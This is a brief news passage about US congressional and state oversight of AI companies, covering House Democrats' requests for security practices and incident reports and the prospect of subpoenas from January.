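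Congressional committees can investigate AI companies without the president's approval. In October, Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases of AI tools doing things their designers had not intended. As members of the minority, they could not compel the companies to answer. From January, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena documents and make executives testify under oath, as Casar wants. Officials in California and New York could then compare that testimony with the safety plans and incident reports their state laws require.
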